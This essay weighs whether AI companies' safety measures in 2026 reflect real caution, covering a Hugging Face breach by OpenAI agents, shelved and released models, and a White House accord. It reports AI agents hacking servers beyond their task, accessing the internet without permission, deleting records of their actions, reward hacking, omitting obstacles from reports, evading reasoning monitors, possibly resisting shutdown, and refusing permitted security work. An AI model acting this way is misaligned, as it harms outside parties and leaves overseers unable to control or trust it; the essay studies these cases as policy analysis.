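The OpenAI agents were trying to complete tests of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* adds that some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

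OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble beforehand. Around late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. Stopping it would probably have done little more than delay an experiment. OpenAI's response looks more like carelessness than a decision to put profit first, although a company in less of a hurry might have investigated.

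OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned a reward for success, even though nobody had wanted to pay for an agent that did this.

After the attack, OpenAI accepted much larger costs. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost about $200 million. Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

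Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly cite this as a case of a company learning that poor control is expensive and spending money to improve it. But OpenAI spent that money only after its agents had attacked another company. The model mainly responsible was a research model that no customer could buy, so customers could not reject it. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that developers can use a dangerous model themselves before the market can influence it.

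Market pressure may not have made OpenAI slow down, either. TechSpot notes that the company announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against developers that refused to slow down. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later in August. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), however, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation and repairs.

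The August measures were apparently not enough. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). OpenAI resumed the work after cutting the models off from the internet.

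### Holding back one model and releasing the next

During that second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The announcement left OpenAI without a new flagship model a day before its annual conference for software developers.

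OpenAI has not said what the decision cost. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5 percent, going without it for seven weeks would have cost about $270 million, based on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. That is 2.5 percent of the quarter's operating loss. The cost could be higher if business customers moved to Anthropic and stayed there. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

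Customers would have noticed some of the model's faults themselves. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The case therefore fits the sceptics' view that safety and profit often favour the same decisions, and it can't show what OpenAI would do about a fault that harmed only outsiders.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising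 tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released a successor with the same kind of fault. The fault may have been much milder in the successor, but the published comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had fixed most of the problem or become more willing to accept it.

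OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra less useful to some paying customers so that it would give criminals less help. In one of the company's tests, the model used recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the software beneath it to run its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore made the model refuse more security requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this left it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

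OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale despite known dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it within days, with extra safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the company admitted the model was better at hiding.

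Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with holding GPT-6.1 Astra back but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. OpenAI set its own standard both in September, when it chose caution, and in November, when it was free to choose otherwise.

### When secrecy costs little

Anthropic and OpenAI faced an easier choice in December over the weaknesses their unreleased models had found in internet cryptography. In their joint statement, they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

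The two companies gave up the scientific credit they would have got for publishing, and both plan to switch their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027. Publishing could have harmed them far more. It could have put their own customers at risk, and a company that helped thieves read private data could expect lawsuits and new regulation. Secrecy also keeps the methods from competitors.

This supports the view that developers act carefully when a danger would quickly affect their own business. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if caution meant losing customers to a rival, since two leading rivals acted together. Withholding the methods also does not remove the ability from the models, and both companies still have a use for models this good at mathematics.

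### Lawsuits after the harm

Character.AI sold access to chatbots that played invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide that February. Other families sued later. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Futurism reported that the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

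The company restricted its product about 21 months after the boy's death, so the prospect of such lawsuits did not lead it to act before anyone died. The lawsuits may have protected later users, although bad publicity and pressure from regulators also gave the company reason to act. The lawsuits do not fully explain the bankruptcy either, because running chatbots is expensive and the company had given up some of its most devoted users.

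The company's investors avoided much of the loss. In August 2024, two months before the first of these lawsuits, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that bought out investors and hired the founders. The families also sued Google, so it faced some of the legal risk, but investors who sold before the lawsuits had little financial reason to regret funding the product.

In early December 2026 a buyer bid just over $32 million for Character.AI's platform at auction, about 3 percent of the company's former value. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company must share what is left with its other creditors. The company's assets included users' private conversations, and forty-two attorneys general objected to selling them. Character.AI says the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer.

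Lawsuits can still make other companies more careful. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed the legislation that OpenAI, Lehane's employer, supported, including a Californian bill that would require age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots. OpenAI had also faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Courts could deal with these cases because the victims' families could sue, which might be impossible after a much larger disaster.

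### The call to slow down

Amodei proposed a more general kind of restraint in September 2026. In a public letter that July, 1,386 people who worked for frontier developers had already asked the American government to support international work on ways to regulate the pace of AI development. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

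By September Amodei had changed his mind about waiting, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

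He suggested three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The outside evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. They may discover and report things that embarrass the company, but this step does not require Anthropic to train its models more slowly.

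The second step would affect profits much more, and Amodei did not offer to take it alone. He wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, and an agreement on how fast to improve their products could face similar objections. He also argued that American companies should not slow down if Chinese developers were free to keep advancing. He thought a coordinated slowdown could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a slowdown would be more like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, from which both firms profit, than a sacrifice.

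Altman agreed publicly, saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed too. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared that the United States would lose ground to China. His refusal left the companies without the government support they needed for the second step and made the third step very unlikely for now.

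### What the White House accord asked for

On 29 September, a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord asks each company for four layers of protection. The company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

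The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026). If a company can choose and pay its own auditor, it can avoid a strict one. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies will meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the standards for their own audits.

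Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't cover how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

The companies gave up very little by signing. They had already promised some of these measures, and a company that broke its word would face only bad publicity. The accord could still be useful if its auditors find faults that employees missed or ignored, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The accord also says that turning the measures into law may make sense. Doing so would remove the advantage of a company that skipped them.

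### Three explanations for the companies' caution

Companies that are racing each other could have several reasons for asking to slow down, and each would lead to different predictions about their behavior. They may be frightened but unable to stop alone, they may want to keep smaller competitors out, or they may be trying to look responsible before selling shares.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
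|---|---|
| Sincere alarm, held back by competition | Companies take precautions they can afford, ask for limits that also bind their rivals, and keep racing until they get them |
| Protection of established companies | Companies favour rules that small or foreign rivals would find hardest to meet |
| Preparation for share sales | Companies are most cautious before a sale, avoid precautions that cost much revenue, and lose interest afterwards |

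The best evidence of sincere alarm comes from employees. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who say that AI is rapidly outgrowing human control. Some think the companies should stop training new models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm over AI safety*. If the alarm were only publicity, staff would have little reason to express even greater fears anonymously. However, some of them also fear that their executives will put profit first, so the employees' sincerity does not show that the executives are sincere.

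Pachocki is both an employee and a leader of OpenAI. On 22 November he argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them (Exame, 2026, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*). This limit would restrict OpenAI before almost anyone else.

A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had said publicly in its 2025 safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. The rule is consistent with sincere alarm under competition, but also with wanting an excuse.

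Evidence is mixed on whether the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Both would help his company commercially, whether or not they improved safety. OpenAI wants the strictest rules to apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable models, and wants to exempt start-ups. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it simply wanted to protect itself from competitors. However, a limit on the most capable models might still help today's leaders by letting them earn more from the models they already have.

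The timing of the companies' share sales suggests that the sales may have encouraged their caution. Amodei published his essay about two months before Anthropic sold its shares, and business customers and investors may like a careful company. But Anthropic also told investors that its models might resist shutdown, which is unlikely to reassure them, even if it protects the company from lawsuits. OpenAI held back a flagship model while it was still preparing its own share sale, which it has since postponed until next year. A company that cared only about the sale would more likely have released the model and hoped nobody noticed its faults.

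Development has continued rapidly since the call to slow down. In November, METR found that time horizons were still doubling every few months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month and six days later began adding a conversational version of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases or training, but Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said it can slow down or hold back a model even when this is costly.

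The continued race does little to help us tell the three explanations apart, because we would expect it under any of them. Trump's refusal makes this even harder. A company can safely ask for a limit it knows the government won't impose, and a frightened company would have to ask for the same limit because it couldn't slow its rivals by itself. If a government did propose a limit, we would learn much more from the companies' lobbying than from their essays.

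More than one of these explanations can be true. An executive may honestly fear the technology and still find it easiest to support the precautions that suit his company. On the present evidence, sincere alarm held back by competition explains the most. The other two explanations don't easily explain OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model, which cost money, and none of these measures took a leading developer out of the race for long. For share sales, a better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic has to explain any costly delay to public shareholders.

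### Decisions that outsiders do not see

The public learns about most of these decisions from the companies or from people who leak them. OpenAI's agents were using the internet without permission in May, but the public learned of it only when the company published its investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about it. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still left some things undisclosed.

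Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety but almost none to announce that they overruled an employee who wanted a delay, so the public record probably makes them look more cautious than they are. Some restraint also goes unrecorded, because a team may quietly abandon an experiment or postpone a model that nobody outside the company was expecting.

A company can also withhold a model from the public and keep using it internally. Infobae reports that people at both companies are discussing whether to do this with future frontier models. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse the models, but it would do much less to prevent a loss of control. As an Anthropic spokesman told Axios, keeping a model secret does not make it safe. Withholding a model may not cost the developer much, because it can still use the model to build the next one.

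Safety reports let outsiders see some of the releases that went ahead despite known faults. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra lists several faults, but it does not show whether anyone at the company argued against the release. Evaluators working inside a developer could record every decision to release a model despite known faults, including the objections that managers overruled. The public would still need the company's permission to read those records, as it did for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment.
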